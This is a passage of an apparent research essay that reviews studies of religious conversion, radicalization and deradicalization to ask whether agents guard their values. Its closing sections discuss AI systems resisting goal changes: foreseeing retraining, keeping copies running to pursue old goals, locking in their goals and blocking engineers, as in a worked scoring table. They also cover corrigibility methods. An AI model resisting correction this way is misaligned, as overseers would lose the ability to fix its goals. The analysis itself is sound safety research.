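Lesage, Starr and Miner (2025), in *Around the World, Many People Are Leaving Their Childhood Religions*, report on surveys of nearly 80,000 adults in 36 countries, who gave their childhood and current religions. These differed for half of South Koreans, 36% of Dutch people, 28% of Americans and 21% of Brazilians, but for at most 5% of people in India, Israel, Nigeria and Thailand. Most of the switching was from a religion to none. Switching is less common worldwide. Pew Research Center, which ran the surveys, estimates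 that 10% of adults under 55 who grew up in a religion have switched.

### A new label or new values?

Alper, Tevington and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?*, put the share of Americans who have changed religion at 35% instead of 28%. Both figures come from the same survey of 36,908 people, but only the higher one includes people who moved between Catholicism and Protestantism. Neither includes people who moved between Protestant denominations, such as from Methodist to Baptist.

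These figures measure religious labels, which can change while a person's values stay the same. Of Americans with no religion, 78% say an important reason they have none is that they can be moral without it. People can also keep a label for reasons other than belief. Among Americans who grew up Jewish and still identify as Jewish by religion, 60% say an important reason is that they like the traditions, and 57% say an important reason is that they like the sense of community.

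People's values can also change while their religious affiliation stays the same. Anthony and Robbins (2004), in *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements*, note that "conversion" has historically meant a transformation of the self more often than a move to another group. A lukewarm Catholic who becomes fervent has converted in this older sense, but a survey of religious affiliation would record no change.

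### Struck down, recruited or searching

Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) contrast two views of religious conversion. In the classic view, converts neither seek the change nor expect it. In the New Testament, for example, Paul was travelling to Damascus to arrest Christians when a light from heaven threw him to the ground and he heard the voice of Jesus. He was soon preaching Christianity himself. In the more recent view, people search actively and change gradually, partly by reasoning.

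An influential theory from the 1960s combines parts of both views. For Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark studied a small American group that followed a Korean who called himself the "Lord of the Second Advent". (This was the early Unification Church, though they disguised the names.) They proposed seven conditions for conversion, each of which narrows the pool of possible converts:

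1. The person has felt under strain for a long time.
2. She tends to think about her problems in religious terms.
3. She has come to see herself as a religious seeker.
4. She meets the group at a turning point in her life.
5. She forms a close bond with at least one member.
6. She has few ties outside the group, or those ties lose their hold on her.
7. She spends a great deal of time with members. (Only converts who go on to work actively for the group need to meet this condition.)

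One example is Lester, a graduate student who had left a seminary after about a year. He believed he was destined to revitalise the church, and had tried spiritualist groups but found them uninterested in larger questions. Then he met the group's missionary. Lofland and Stark had full information on 15 of the group's first 21 converts, and all of it fitted the model. But they had built the model by observing these same people, so it needed testing on another group.

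Snow and Phillips (1980) provided that test in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*. David Snow spent a year and a half as a nominal member of Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement in America, and he and Cynthia Phillips analysed 504 testimonies from its newspaper. Members recalled an average of three problems each from before they joined, which fits the idea that converts had been under strain, but problems were also common among other Americans. In a 1957 survey, about 41% of adults reported trouble in their marriages, 75% reported trouble raising their children, and 19% had at some time felt close to a nervous breakdown. Snow and Phillips found little support for the model as a whole. The two conditions they considered essential were close bonds with members and a lot of time spent with them. Greil and Rudy, in *What Have We Learned from Process Models*, reached the same conclusion from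 ten case studies of different groups.

If they are right, many converts may resemble neither Paul nor Lester. A person can choose to spend her evenings with new friends without foreseeing that she will come to share their faith. A new lawyer who models herself on a partner she admires may change in much the same way.

Other researchers emphasise the convert's own efforts. Richardson argues in *A critique of brainwashing claims* that most people who join new religions are seekers who want to change and use the groups to do it. Rambo (1989) gives a broader account in which conversion is a process that depends on a person's culture, relationships and personality as well as on the religion itself. Smith and Stewart tested Rambo's later version of this theory in *Becoming Believers* by observing conversion as it happened. A researcher joined five new members of a spiritualist group and attended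 all its activities for eighteen months. The members' thinking changed through a complex process that their circumstances helped to shape, which fits Rambo better than it fits Paul. But the five had already chosen to join, so the study can't show how many converts began as seekers.

### Nine in ten went home

In the 1970s, the Unification Church became the main test case for the claim that new religions brainwash people. Its young Western converts worked long hours selling flowers in the street and married partners picked by its founder, Sun Myung Moon. Sometimes the couples didn't share a language. Many parents could explain this only as mind control. Some paid tens of thousands of dollars to "deprogrammers", who kidnapped adult members and held them until they renounced their faith.

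The British sociologist Eileen Barker got access to the church after a member complained to her that another academic was relying on the press and a disaffected ex-member. *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011) describes the two years it took to agree terms. Barker insisted on independent funding and a complete list of British members, so that she could select interviewees at random. Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time and gave questionnaires to members and to comparison groups.

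The most important part of her research followed more than 1,000 people who attended residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent did not join, and most who joined left by their own choice within two years. According to a 1984 review in The Spectator of her book about this research, 4% of those who attended a workshop were full-time members after two years.

An American study of 104 potential recruits had similar results. According to *Psychological induction into the large-group*, by the psychiatrist Marc Galanter, 71% dropped out after the first two days and 9% eventually joined.

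Barker concluded that the church's techniques were "neither irresistible nor irreversible". This is strong evidence against what deprogrammers were telling parents. If the workshops could do to anyone what the dean's brainwashers did to Beth, far more than one person in ten would have joined. The church presumably recruited an even smaller share of the strangers it approached in the street, since the people at the workshops had already agreed to go.

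The low success rate doesn't show that the few who joined did so freely, since a method that fails on most people can still deceive the rest. The differences between joiners and other people matter more, and Galanter's tests give some idea of them. People who stayed on after the first two days already felt closer to the group and accepted more of its beliefs than those who went home. Among those who stayed on, the people who finally joined accepted no more of its beliefs than those who dropped out later, but they had weaker ties to people outside the group. This may mean that lonely people were easier to recruit, or that people with fewer ties had less to give up.

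The converts also had their own reasons for joining. In *The Unification Church*, Barker (2018) argues that outsiders overlooked how much the church's religious teaching attracted people, most of whom were well educated and middle class. Richardson cites her finding that youthful idealism made people more likely to join.

### Can coercion begin after someone joins?

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki (2005) defends the idea of brainwashing, which he defines as a process that makes existing converts so committed that their commitment resembles an addiction. He thinks critics have attacked the wrong claim, since recruitment rates are irrelevant to his. He also denies that brainwashing destroys free will. He is interested in how groups make leaving harder, which makes the choice less free in the way that a heavy fine would.

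A member of the Unification Church who has given up her career and her old friends could leave at any time, but she would have nowhere to go. She might stay for the same reason as an Amish woman who can't face losing her sisters.

Such a process could still have only limited power, since Barker found that most people who joined left within two years without anyone rescuing them. In a more extreme example from Richardson, more than 57,000 people joined The Family, formerly the Children of God, over 25 years, but it had only about 3,000 adult members at the end. Evidence from prisoners is also weaker than people often assume. Anthony and Robbins cite a 1956 review of American prisoners in the Korean War, which found that those who really adopted their captors' ideas had already been somewhat sympathetic to them.

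This evidence doesn't show why the remaining 4% stayed. Some may have believed as sincerely as Ruth believes in her new priorities, and others may have felt trapped. Researchers could learn more if a group guaranteed departing members a year's rent and let them keep seeing their friends. Anyone who then left had probably stayed because they lacked money for rent or feared losing their friends. Those who still stayed would be more likely to value the life itself, though this wouldn't show how they came to value it.

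### What people say about leaving

Alper and colleagues found that 85% of Americans who had changed religion did so by the age of 30. Of those who went from a religion to none, 53% left before they were 18. Many of these teenagers had never chosen the religion they left, so some may have been forming their own values for the first time rather than changing them.

The survey also asked people who had left their childhood religion to rate possible reasons. The table shows the share who called each reason extremely or very important. Most of the former Protestants in the first column now have no religion.

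| Reason for leaving | Left Protestantism | Left another religion and became Protestant |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped believing the teachings | 45% | 35% |
| Gradually drifted away | 40% | 25% |
| It wasn't important in their life | 38% | 20% |
| Unhappy with teachings on social and political issues | 33% | 26% |
| Spiritual needs not met | 22% | 51% |
| Felt called to a new faith | 13% | 49% |
| Married someone of a different religion | 9% | 16% |
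| Moved to a new community | 7% | 17% |

People who became Protestants more often described something they wanted and were not getting, while former Protestants more often described something that had faded. Part of this difference is to be expected, since someone who now has no religion is unlikely to say that a new faith called her. But the difference still suggests that people who join a religion are more likely to have sought the change than people who leave one.

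"Gradually drifted away" probably describes a change that people noticed only when it was well advanced. "Stopped believing" is harder to classify, because people usually can't decide to stop believing something. One person may have lost their faith with relief, and another after praying for years to keep it. The survey's list of reasons didn't distinguish between these cases, although only the second person was trying to guard their faith.

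### Stories told from the new point of view

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people looking back. In *The sociology of conversion narratives*, McKinnon asks how a sociologist can use a convert's story to explain the conversion when the conversion has changed how the convert tells it. A woman whose new religion teaches that life without it is empty will tend to remember her old life as empty. Lofland and Stark noticed that converts often described how terrible life had been before and how wonderful it was now, yet their model of conversion starts with the strain that converts remembered.

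Researchers can rarely check converts' stories because, as Warburg points out in *Theorising conversion*, outsiders seldom record a conversion while it is happening. Much of the research on leaving a faith has the same weakness. Heinz Streib's 1999 study of young people who had joined or left fundamentalist Christianity, listed in the bibliography *Religious Conversion and Switching*, also relied on their life stories.

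Former members' stories depend partly on how they left. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, reports that people who had been through deprogramming condemned their old groups much more strongly than people who had left on their own. Richardson attributes this to what deprogrammers taught them, since a successful deprogramming ended with the person agreeing that the group had brainwashed her. But parents may have hired deprogrammers in the worst cases, and those members would have had more to condemn.

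People's stories about their past can still be accurate about events. Kent and Swanson (2017) examined two court cases in which former members testified against current ones. They found that most of the former members' information was credible and that current members often lied. But a woman who correctly reports that her group took her wages may still be wrong about why she joined it.

The high-school students who changed their minds about busing underestimated how much they had changed, but converts seem more likely to exaggerate how much they have changed, perhaps because religious groups expect them to have a story of transformation. People who leave a religion may underestimate the change, as the students did. Some who say their religion was never important to them may have cared about it a good deal at the time.

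### Which changed first?

People may switch or leave a religion because their values have already changed, or their values may change afterwards under the influence of a new community. Surveys that question people only once can't show which change came first. Among Americans who grew up in a religion, for example, 73% of Republicans still identify with it, compared with 56% of Democrats. Some Democrats may have left because they disliked their church's politics, and others may have moved to the left after they stopped going. Of those whose childhood experiences of religion were mostly positive, 84% have kept their religion, compared with 24% of those whose experiences were mostly negative, but Alper and colleagues warn that people who leave may come to remember their childhoods more negatively.

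Galanter's study is better evidence, because he tested people during the workshops, before any of them joined. Those who stayed past the first two days already had more sympathy for the church's beliefs than those who left. This resembles the studies of police recruits and business students, whose values already suited their new setting near the start. But Galanter's finding is about beliefs, not values, and three weeks of workshops are too short to show the effects of years of membership. To establish whether people's values change before or after their religion does, researchers would have to measure the values of a large group of young people every year or two and wait for some of them to change religion.

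### Did deeper values survive?

People like Lester, who went from group to group looking for a faith, most clearly sought to change. Paul did not seek or foresee his conversion, though he endorsed it afterwards. The potential recruits Barker studied were free to decline, and nine in ten did. Those who joined may not have foreseen how membership would alter their priorities, so it isn't clear that they accepted that change.

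The clearest resistance came from members whose parents had them kidnapped. Barker reports that they often returned to the movement more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents. They were protecting values they had held for perhaps a year or two. People can evidently guard a new value as fiercely as an old one, although some of these members may have been reacting mainly to the kidnapping.

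Many people who change religion also keep a deeper value. Paul was zealous for God before and after his conversion, which he saw as discovering what God wanted. Lester had hoped to revitalise Christianity before he found a group that promised to restore the whole world. A quarter of former Protestants say their religion's treatment of women was an important reason they left. If they remember correctly, they left to stay true to a value they already held, which is much closer to goal preservation than to a change of final goals.

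Other converts seem to have changed more deeply. Merwin, another early convert in Lofland and Stark's study, had dreamed of building a business empire but went bankrupt trying to turn a house into student lodgings. He then joined a group whose members typically lived together and paid their wages into a common fund. He may have stopped wanting wealth, or he may have given up on it because he had failed to get it.

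Members expected God to restore the world to the condition of the Garden of Eden by 1967, and their reactions when this didn't happen could show what they valued. A convert who had joined to help save the world had good reason to reconsider in 1968. If she didn't much mind the failure, as long as she could go on living with her friends, then she had acquired a new final goal without looking for one.

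## Do radicalization and leaving extremism show people guarding their values?

Researchers who study radicalization, the process of coming to support or use political violence, have had to learn to distinguish beliefs from behaviour. A suicide bomber may have held his values for only a few months, even though dying for a cause seems like the fiercest way to guard them. A man who gives up violence may still believe everything he believed when he took it up.

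### Radical opinions and radical actions

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several researchers described radicalization as a series of stages in which a person feels a grievance, accepts an ideology and finally turns to violence. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, instead propose two separate pyramids. The opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about a cause, through those who sympathise with it and those who think it justifies violence, to those who feel personally obliged to fight. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and lawbreakers, to people who attack civilians. Someone can skip levels, and can be near the top of one pyramid and at the bottom of the other.

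In polls, at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain said suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified. That comes to about 50,000 adults in each country, compared with perhaps a few hundred involved in jihadist action. McCauley and Moskalenko conclude that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. In *QAnon*, Moskalenko and McCauley (2021) make a similar point about an American conspiracy theory that had millions of believers but posed a relatively small threat of radical action.

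These figures don't show that opinions are harmless. Suppose 50,000 people in a population of a million think violence is justified, and 200 of them turn to violence, along with 100 people from the rest of the population. Then 99.6% of those with radical opinions never act, but people with radical opinions are still nearly 40 times as likely to act as everyone else.

People also join violent groups without holding radical opinions. They may follow a friend or brother who is already involved, want status or excitement, or hope to escape their problems. Marc Sageman studied 172 participants in jihad against the West and found that family and friendship ties were central to how they got involved. Some of the people he describes took up the ideology only after joining. The research centre ICSVE likewise reports that recruits may gradually embrace a group's ideology if the group meets their needs.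 Such recruits may not have foreseen this change, let alone sought it, like the religious converts who made friends with members before sharing their faith.

Some people seem to act on values they already held. Clayton Waagner opposed abortion before he held his stillborn granddaughter and thought of similar bodies lost to abortion. He later shut down clinics across the United States with anthrax threats. McCauley and Moskalenko admit that cases like his, in which a lone attacker acts out of sympathy for victims, challenge their model.

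### The need to matter

Kruglanski, Gelfand and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Psychology of Radicalization and Deradicalization* that violent extremism requires a need, a narrative and a network. The need is to matter and be respected, which humiliation or a chance of glory can trigger. The narrative presents violence as a way to earn that respect, and the network is the people who share the narrative and honour those who act on it. These can come in any order. As the commitment grows, it crowds out a person's other goals. A member of the suicide squad of the Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate Tamil state in Sri Lanka, told the researchers, "Family and relationships are forgotten in that place."

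Among detained Tigers, those who had recently felt more ashamed, angry or insignificant were also more supportive of violence. In a laboratory experiment, people who had just failed at a rigged video game were more likely than winners to choose to do the next task in a group. This fits the theory, but joining a group for a chance to win a chocolate bar is very different from joining an armed movement. *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions* compared 12 known risk factors in 40 countries. The ones that held up included obsessive passion, a readiness to excuse wrongdoing and a sense of discrimination, which roughly match Kruglanski's three ingredients. However, the study measured what individuals said they might do and could not observe how networks affect them.

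McCauley and Moskalenko argue that significance quest theory is too general. Kruglanski and colleagues count revenge, feminism and devotion to a leader as forms of the quest for significance, and almost any other motive seems to fit too.

If Kruglanski and colleagues are right, though, many extremists hold their cause less firmly than they seem to, because it is partly a way to feel that they matter. Kruglanski and colleagues cite an experiment in which reminders of death made Shia Muslims in Iran more hostile to the West. When participants also read verses from the Qur'an about compassion, the reminders made them less hostile to the United States. If a man stops fighting and takes up charity work because either would earn him respect, he has kept his final goal and changed how he pursues it.

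### Refusing to sell

The best evidence that people guard a value for its own sake comes from research on "sacred values", which people refuse to trade for material benefits. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All participants opposed compromise on the issues in question, and 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees rejected any trade, however much it would benefit their people. The researchers called this second group "moral absolutists".

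The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. One version contained only a painful compromise, another added a material benefit, and the third added a symbolic concession by the other side. Each group considered two such deals, and the table shows one per group.

| Group | Compromise | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
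| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

When the deal included a benefit, participants who weren't absolutists objected less, but absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. The symbolic concession had the opposite effect on absolutists. It roughly halved the odds that students would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that refugees would say they felt joy on hearing of a suicide attack. Yet it gave them little of practical value. In the settlers' deal, for instance, the basic version already kept the refugees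 out of Israel. The concessions also didn't make participants more confident that the deal would work.

Someone who only wanted to keep the land would refuse the billion dollars, but he wouldn't find the deal worse because the money was offered. The absolutists also seem committed to the principle that such things are not for sale. Ordinary reactance doesn't easily explain their anger, since people with merely strong preferences softened when they heard the same offers.

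The deals were hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by saying "never." Even with one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the predicted direction, the evidence that symbolic concessions reduced settlers' average support for violence was weak (*p* ≈ 0.06). The researchers also couldn't randomly assign people to be absolutists, and absolutists may differ from other people in ways besides their sacred values. But Scott Atran, quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), reports that material offers have also backfired in research with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians.

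Later research suggests that whole populations are more flexible. In *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians evaluated 256 possible deals, and both sides preferred 55 of them to the status quo. The most popular deals offered practical benefits, such as freedom of movement. Some also included recognising Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people, a concession similar to one that angered absolutist students in 2007. The two studies are compatible, because a population can favour a deal overall even if a large minority would never accept it. In *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts*, learning about a future threat to democracy changed some non-religious Israelis' attitudes. They may have been weighing one value against another, which people find easier than weighing a value against money.

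These experiments also don't directly test goal preservation. The deals asked settlers to give up land they still cared about, not to stop caring about it, and a person can refuse such a deal without minding whether he will care less in twenty years. To test whether absolutists guard the value itself, researchers could invite them to a year of friendly meetings with the other side, after telling them that most people who attend become less absolute. Those who declined for that reason would be refusing something like Gandhi's pill.

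### Leaving with one's beliefs intact

Researchers distinguish two ways of leaving extremism, either of which can happen without the other. *The use of psychological interventions in tertiary prevention programs* (Muibu, Vasaturo and colleagues, 2025) defines disengagement as withdrawing from violence or from a violent group, and deradicalization as abandoning an extremist identity and worldview.

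Kruglanski and colleagues quote several former members of ETA, which fought for Basque independence from Spain. One left after three years because he had done his share at the expense of his personal life, but said his thinking about armed struggle "hasn't changed in the least." Another was approaching forty and wanted to get married. A third gave up on violence because he decided it would never bring independence. Only one, who read the Gospels in prison and repented, clearly describes a moral conversion.

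The first man is the hardest to classify. Kruglanski and colleagues would say he had partly deradicalized, since he no longer thought violence was right for *him*. In Schwartz's terms, the cause may have become less important relative to the rest of his life without him rejecting it. He doesn't seem to have resisted that change, even though it was a loss by his earlier priorities.

Some programmes try to change extremists' minds by appealing to values they already hold. In Saudi Arabia, Yemen, Singapore and elsewhere, Muslim clerics have argued to detainees that the Qur'an forbids violence against civilians. Leaders of the Islamic Group, once a major terrorist organisation in Egypt, published 25 volumes urging their followers to give up violence. A follower who agreed could see himself as becoming a better Muslim, so wanting to guard his faith would have given him a reason to change.

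### The detained Tamil Tigers

The best-known evidence on deradicalization comes from Sri Lanka, where the government detained about 12,000 people after defeating the Tamil Tigers in 2009. *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (Webber, Chernikova and colleagues, 2017) evaluates a programme that aimed to give detainees new ways to feel significant. According to Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work*, the programme offered counselling, lessons in subjects from mathematics to motor mechanics, and mentoring by successful Tamils, including athletes and film stars. Over a year, support for violent extremism fell more among 490 detainees in the full programme than among 111 who got a minimal version. In a second study, 179 former fighters held less extreme views than 144 similar Tamils who had not fought.

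Both groups in the first study had lost the war and were in detention, so defeat alone can't explain the difference between them. But according to Kruglanski and colleagues' early report on the project, the comparison group came from a single facility and was matched to the others rather than randomly assigned. Anything else unusual about that facility could have affected the result.

A more serious problem is that detainees may have made themselves sound more moderate than they were. *Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka’s Post-war ‘Rehabilitation’ Program*, a critique by the Tamil advocacy organisation Ilankai Tamil Sangam, points out that staff were present while detainees answered the questions. It also cites UN findings of torture and sexual violence at eight of the centres, and notes that two of the study's authors had worked with the programme. After their release, many former detainees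 had to keep reporting to the authorities, so they had more reason than their neighbours to sound moderate. Many may also not have been very extreme to begin with, since the government itself considered only 1,351 of the detainees to have been leaders or heavily involved in operations.

Even sincere answers would leave it unclear what had changed. A Tamil who thinks another war would be hopeless can stop supporting violence and still want a separate state. In the Daily FT interview *Addressing psychological needs vital*, Kruglanski reports that women from the suicide squads were often proud of their willingness to die for the cause but ready to start a new life. XCEPT (2022), a review of prison programmes, notes that Sri Lanka's results followed a total military defeat, so the same methods might not work while a movement is still fighting.

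### Changing behaviour is easier than changing beliefs

The *Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Tertiary Prevention Programs* covers programmes for people already involved in violent extremism. Of 11,836 studies published up to 2019, only 17 tested such a programme well enough to include. Attempts to change beliefs were harder to carry out and less effective on average than attempts to help people leave violence and rejoin society. Education, job training and social activities did better than religious instruction or online challenges to an ideology. A check of studies from 2020 to 2024 found largely the same results.

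The reviewers warn that the studies are weak. People who volunteer for a programme may already be leaving extremism, many studies have no proper comparison group, and participants often know which answers will help them. XCEPT found no study that met its ideal standard, which includes following people for more than five years. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if extremists give up their way of life more readily than their beliefs. McCauley (2020) suggests in *The ABC Model* that giving up on changing people's opinions may make it easier to change their actions.

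*What Sustains Wars*, a review of research on the will to fight, seems to conflict with this, since it warns that trying to buy off committed extremists could backfire. But a course in motor mechanics needn't feel like a bribe, because a detainee can take it without admitting that his cause could be bought. The settlers could accept the money only if they also accepted the loss of the land.

### Did the firmness come first?

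Nearly half of the settlers and most of the refugees held sacred values, so people don't need to belong to an armed group to have them. An issue can also become sacred fairly late. Atran found the same backfire over Iran's right to nuclear capability, which originally had no religious meaning. So a recruit from a community in conflict may already have some commitments that he would never give up for money when he joins.

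Belonging to an extremist group seems to produce much of the readiness to kill and die for its cause. In Sageman's account, young men who met at a radical mosque drifted away from their old friends, and only then came to care more about spiritual rewards than material ones. Losing contact with the group may weaken this commitment. In Sri Lanka, former fighters who stayed in touch with one another had more extreme views, though the most committed may have been the most likely to stay in touch. No study cited here measured people's values both before and after they joined, so the evidence that commitment follows membership comes mostly from case histories.

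The sociologist Donatella della Porta studied left-wing, right-wing, Basque and jihadist groups. She found that small cells that had gone underground and lost touch with their sympathisers became more extreme. But their members, who risked their lives for one another, also came to care more about protecting and avenging each other than about advancing their original cause.

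## What do these findings imply about AI systems protecting their goals?

People sometimes guard their goals as the agent in Bostrom's argument would, but they also drift, convert, and take classes that they hope will change them. Some members of underground cells, for example, come to care more about one another than about their original cause. What this implies about AI depends on why people are so open to change.

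Suppose the law student knows roughly how Firm B changes its lawyers and joins it anyway. She may be protecting a deeper goal of having the values she would endorse after careful reflection, and think the work may show her what they are. Or she may have no fixed final goals. In that case, her current concern for immigrants depends on the people around her, and she has never treated it as the standard for the rest of her life. Or she may want to keep her values but be bad at protecting them, because she doesn't quite believe the firm will change her or because she has loans to repay.

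If people are open to changes in their values just because they lack the foresight or means to prevent them, their openness is not reassuring, because an AI system with more of both would protect its goals. If people have no fixed final goals, they show that an agent can be intelligent without guarding its goals. If people protect a deeper goal, an AI system that resembled them might accept some corrections and resist others.

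### What each explanation predicts

Suppose Firm B lets new lawyers give up part of their salary to avoid the work that changes people. The student thinks that, by her present values, the change would be as bad as losing $20,000 a year.

If she lacks only foresight or means, she should pay up to $20,000 multiplied by the probability that the change will happen. That is $2,000 while she thinks the probability is 10%, and $16,000 once good evidence convinces her it is 80%. So people should become less open to change as they learn what changes are coming and get cheap ways to stop them. How a change comes about should matter to them only as a clue to how large or likely it is.

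If she is protecting a deeper goal, her price also depends on *q*, the chance that she would endorse the new values after reflection. Say that gaining values she would endorse is worth $20,000 a year to her, and that gaining values she would reject costs her the same. With an 80% probability of change, she should pay

0.8 × $20,000 × (1 − 2*q*).

This comes to $9,600 when *q* is 0.2 and nothing when *q* is 0.5. When *q* is 0.8, it is minus $9,600, which means she would take a pay cut to get the change. The source of a change matters to her because it affects *q*. She might put *q* at 0.8 for a change that came from years of talking to clients, and at 0.2 for the same change produced by a hidden soundtrack. If she had proof that she would endorse the result either way, she would have no reason to prefer one source over the other, unless her deeper goal includes doing the reflecting herself.

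If she has no fixed final goals, she can still name a price, because she cares about immigrants today. But the price will depend on whether she has just met a client or a recruiter. She might give ten very different answers on ten different days, and you could predict them better from whom she had recently met than from her earlier answers. She may resist pressure she notices, but she wouldn't pay later to undo a change she hadn't noticed.

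| Explanation | Response to a foreseen change | Price she would pay to prevent it | Does the source matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper goal | Resists some changes and seeks others | Depends on whether she expects to endorse the result, and can be negative | Yes, as evidence about the result |
| No fixed final goals | No consistent response | Varies with mood and company | Only when she notices pressure |
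| Lack of foresight or means | Prevents it if she can | Rises with the probability of the change | Only as a clue to the size or likelihood of the change |

Each explanation fits some of the human findings. People seldom foresee the changes they would dislike, which fits a lack of foresight. They dread becoming morally worse but not becoming better, which fits a deeper goal. Many will argue for a position they rejected minutes earlier, as one might expect if they had no fixed goals. Different explanations can also hold for different values in the same person, who may guard her honesty but let her taste in music change freely.

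### When a deeper goal explains too much

In the forum debates about goal preservation, one participant suggested that people who seem to change their goals are mostly changing subgoals, while their central goal of being happy stays the same. He also mentioned a friend who got divorced after treatment for sleep apnoea. The couple had both been sad and angry when they married, and now the friend wasn't. A constant goal of being happy could explain both the marriage and the divorce, but it could have explained staying married just as well.

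"The values she would endorse after reflection" has the same weakness. Suppose the student becomes a partner, stops caring about immigrants and approves of the change. Someone could take her approval as proof that she has reached the values she was looking for, but they could say the same if she quit in disgust. Because this explanation fits every possible outcome, it can't predict what she or an AI system would do.

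To make the claim testable, she would have to commit herself before she joins the firm. She could write down what counts as reflection and name a change she would refuse. For example, she might say she would endorse caring less about immigrants only if she reached that view during a month away from the firm, after hearing from both clients and partners. If she later changes without any such reflection and doesn't mind, that is evidence against a deeper goal.

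The standard a person uses to reflect on her values could also change. A convert may come to trust prayer more than argument, and then endorse her new values by praying about them. If she would give up any standard this way, then saying she has a deeper goal amounts to saying she has no fixed goals. A defender of the deeper goal can always propose a still deeper standard that survived the conversion, but he needs to say what it is before the next change.

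### The case for expecting AI systems to resemble people

The argument for goal preservation explains why an agent with a final goal would keep it, but not why anyone should expect such an agent to exist. People are the best-known general intelligences, and they were not programmed with a utility function. They learned much of what they care about through experience, which strengthened the motives that worked in the situations they met. As a result, their values partly conflict, matter more in some situations than in others, and gain or lose importance over the years.

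Language models also get their goals, if they have any, from learning. Developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing and then reward some kinds of answer over others. This training can change a model's goals even when the change conflicts with the goals it already has, just as growing up can change a child's. If similar processes produce similar results, we should expect AI systems to have many loosely held values rather than one goal that they protect from any change.

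Greater intelligence also doesn't obviously make people more rigid. Another participant in the forum debates thought that clever people are, if anything, more likely to change their goals, for instance after reading a book about what the future could be like. Lack of foresight can't fully explain why people are open to changing their values, because some of Bliss's students saw how corporate work might change them and took the jobs anyway.

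### The case against

An AI system may be able to foresee a change in its values much more exactly than a person can. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't observe in advance the parent she would become. With a model, engineers can train a changed version, ask it a thousand questions and compare its answers with those of the original. A system with access to the same tools could do this too, and would then know which of its current values it would lose.

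Engineers can also change a model directly and quickly, whereas most of the human evidence is about slow changes that come from living, such as the German activists' drift over 18 years. Retraining is more like taking the empathy pill, which Specker and colleagues' participants liked much less than the video game. So even if AI systems did resemble people, the closest comparison might be people whom someone else wants to change by direct intervention.

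A capable system may also have more power than the student to prevent a change in its goals. She needs a salary and friends, and she can't store a copy of her current self. Software can run in several places, and a single surviving copy could keep pursuing the old goal.

People may also be open to changes in their values because they evolved in groups, where those who adopted the customs around them probably got more food and protection than those who didn't. If so, this openness is an adaptation to needing others and not something that comes with intelligence. An AI system, which has no such ancestry, would not necessarily share it.

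Finally, a system might begin with loose, human-like goals and later fix them in place. At any moment, it would better achieve its current goals if they stopped changing, so its earlier and later selves would each want to fix their own. A person can only resolve not to change, but a system that can rewrite itself could make one set of goals permanent. *The basic AI drives* made a similar prediction about self-improving systems. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* says that a smart AI would not, by default, let its developer change its goals if it found a way to prevent this.

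Some of these differences are smaller than they look. Training rewards models for adapting to the people they deal with, which is a little like life in a group. However, a model can adapt to people without taking on their values, as a waiter can with customers.

People's openness to changes in their values refutes the claim that general intelligence always leads an agent to preserve its goals, at least at the human level. It is much weaker evidence of what a particular AI system will do. Better foresight and more power would make a great difference to an agent that wants to keep its goals but can't, and little difference to one with no fixed goals to protect. Judging how far the human findings apply to an AI system therefore requires knowing why people are open to change, and whether the system's goals would stay open to change once it could make them permanent.

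### Building in openness

Developers can try to build AI systems that accept correction, which researchers call *corrigible*, without first knowing whether AI systems will protect their goals. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* points out that developers can't expect to get a system's goals exactly right at the first attempt, so even the most hopeful plans rely on improving them step by step.

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, the AI researcher Rubi Hudson (2025) proposes a way to build a corrigible version of nearly any goal. The system scores each action by the reward it would expect if it could prevent all changes to its goal without giving up any reward. It then picks the action with the highest score, without trying to influence its later scores.

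A made-up example shows why this helps. A system expects to earn 10 points today, plus 90 later if its goal stays the same or 20 later if engineers change it. Blocking the engineers would reduce today's points by one.

| | Leave the engineers alone | Block the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 10 + 20 = 30 | 9 + 90 = 99 |
| Hudson's score | 10 + 90 = 100 | 9 + 90 = 99 |

An ordinary agent blocks the engineers. The transformed agent credits both actions with the 90 points, so blocking only loses it a point. In a way, this deliberately copies a human weakness. People who assume their values will last have no reason to protect them, and the transformed agent chooses as if its goal will last, even if it knows otherwise.

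Hudson proves that these goals lead to the best performance possible for a corrigible goal, and that they discourage a system from deliberately modifying itself. In tests, the method produced corrigible behaviour in simple simulated worlds, and in language models when the researchers applied it through the prompt. The language-model result shows that a model can follow such a rule when instructed to, but it is weaker evidence that training could make the rule part of the model's goals.

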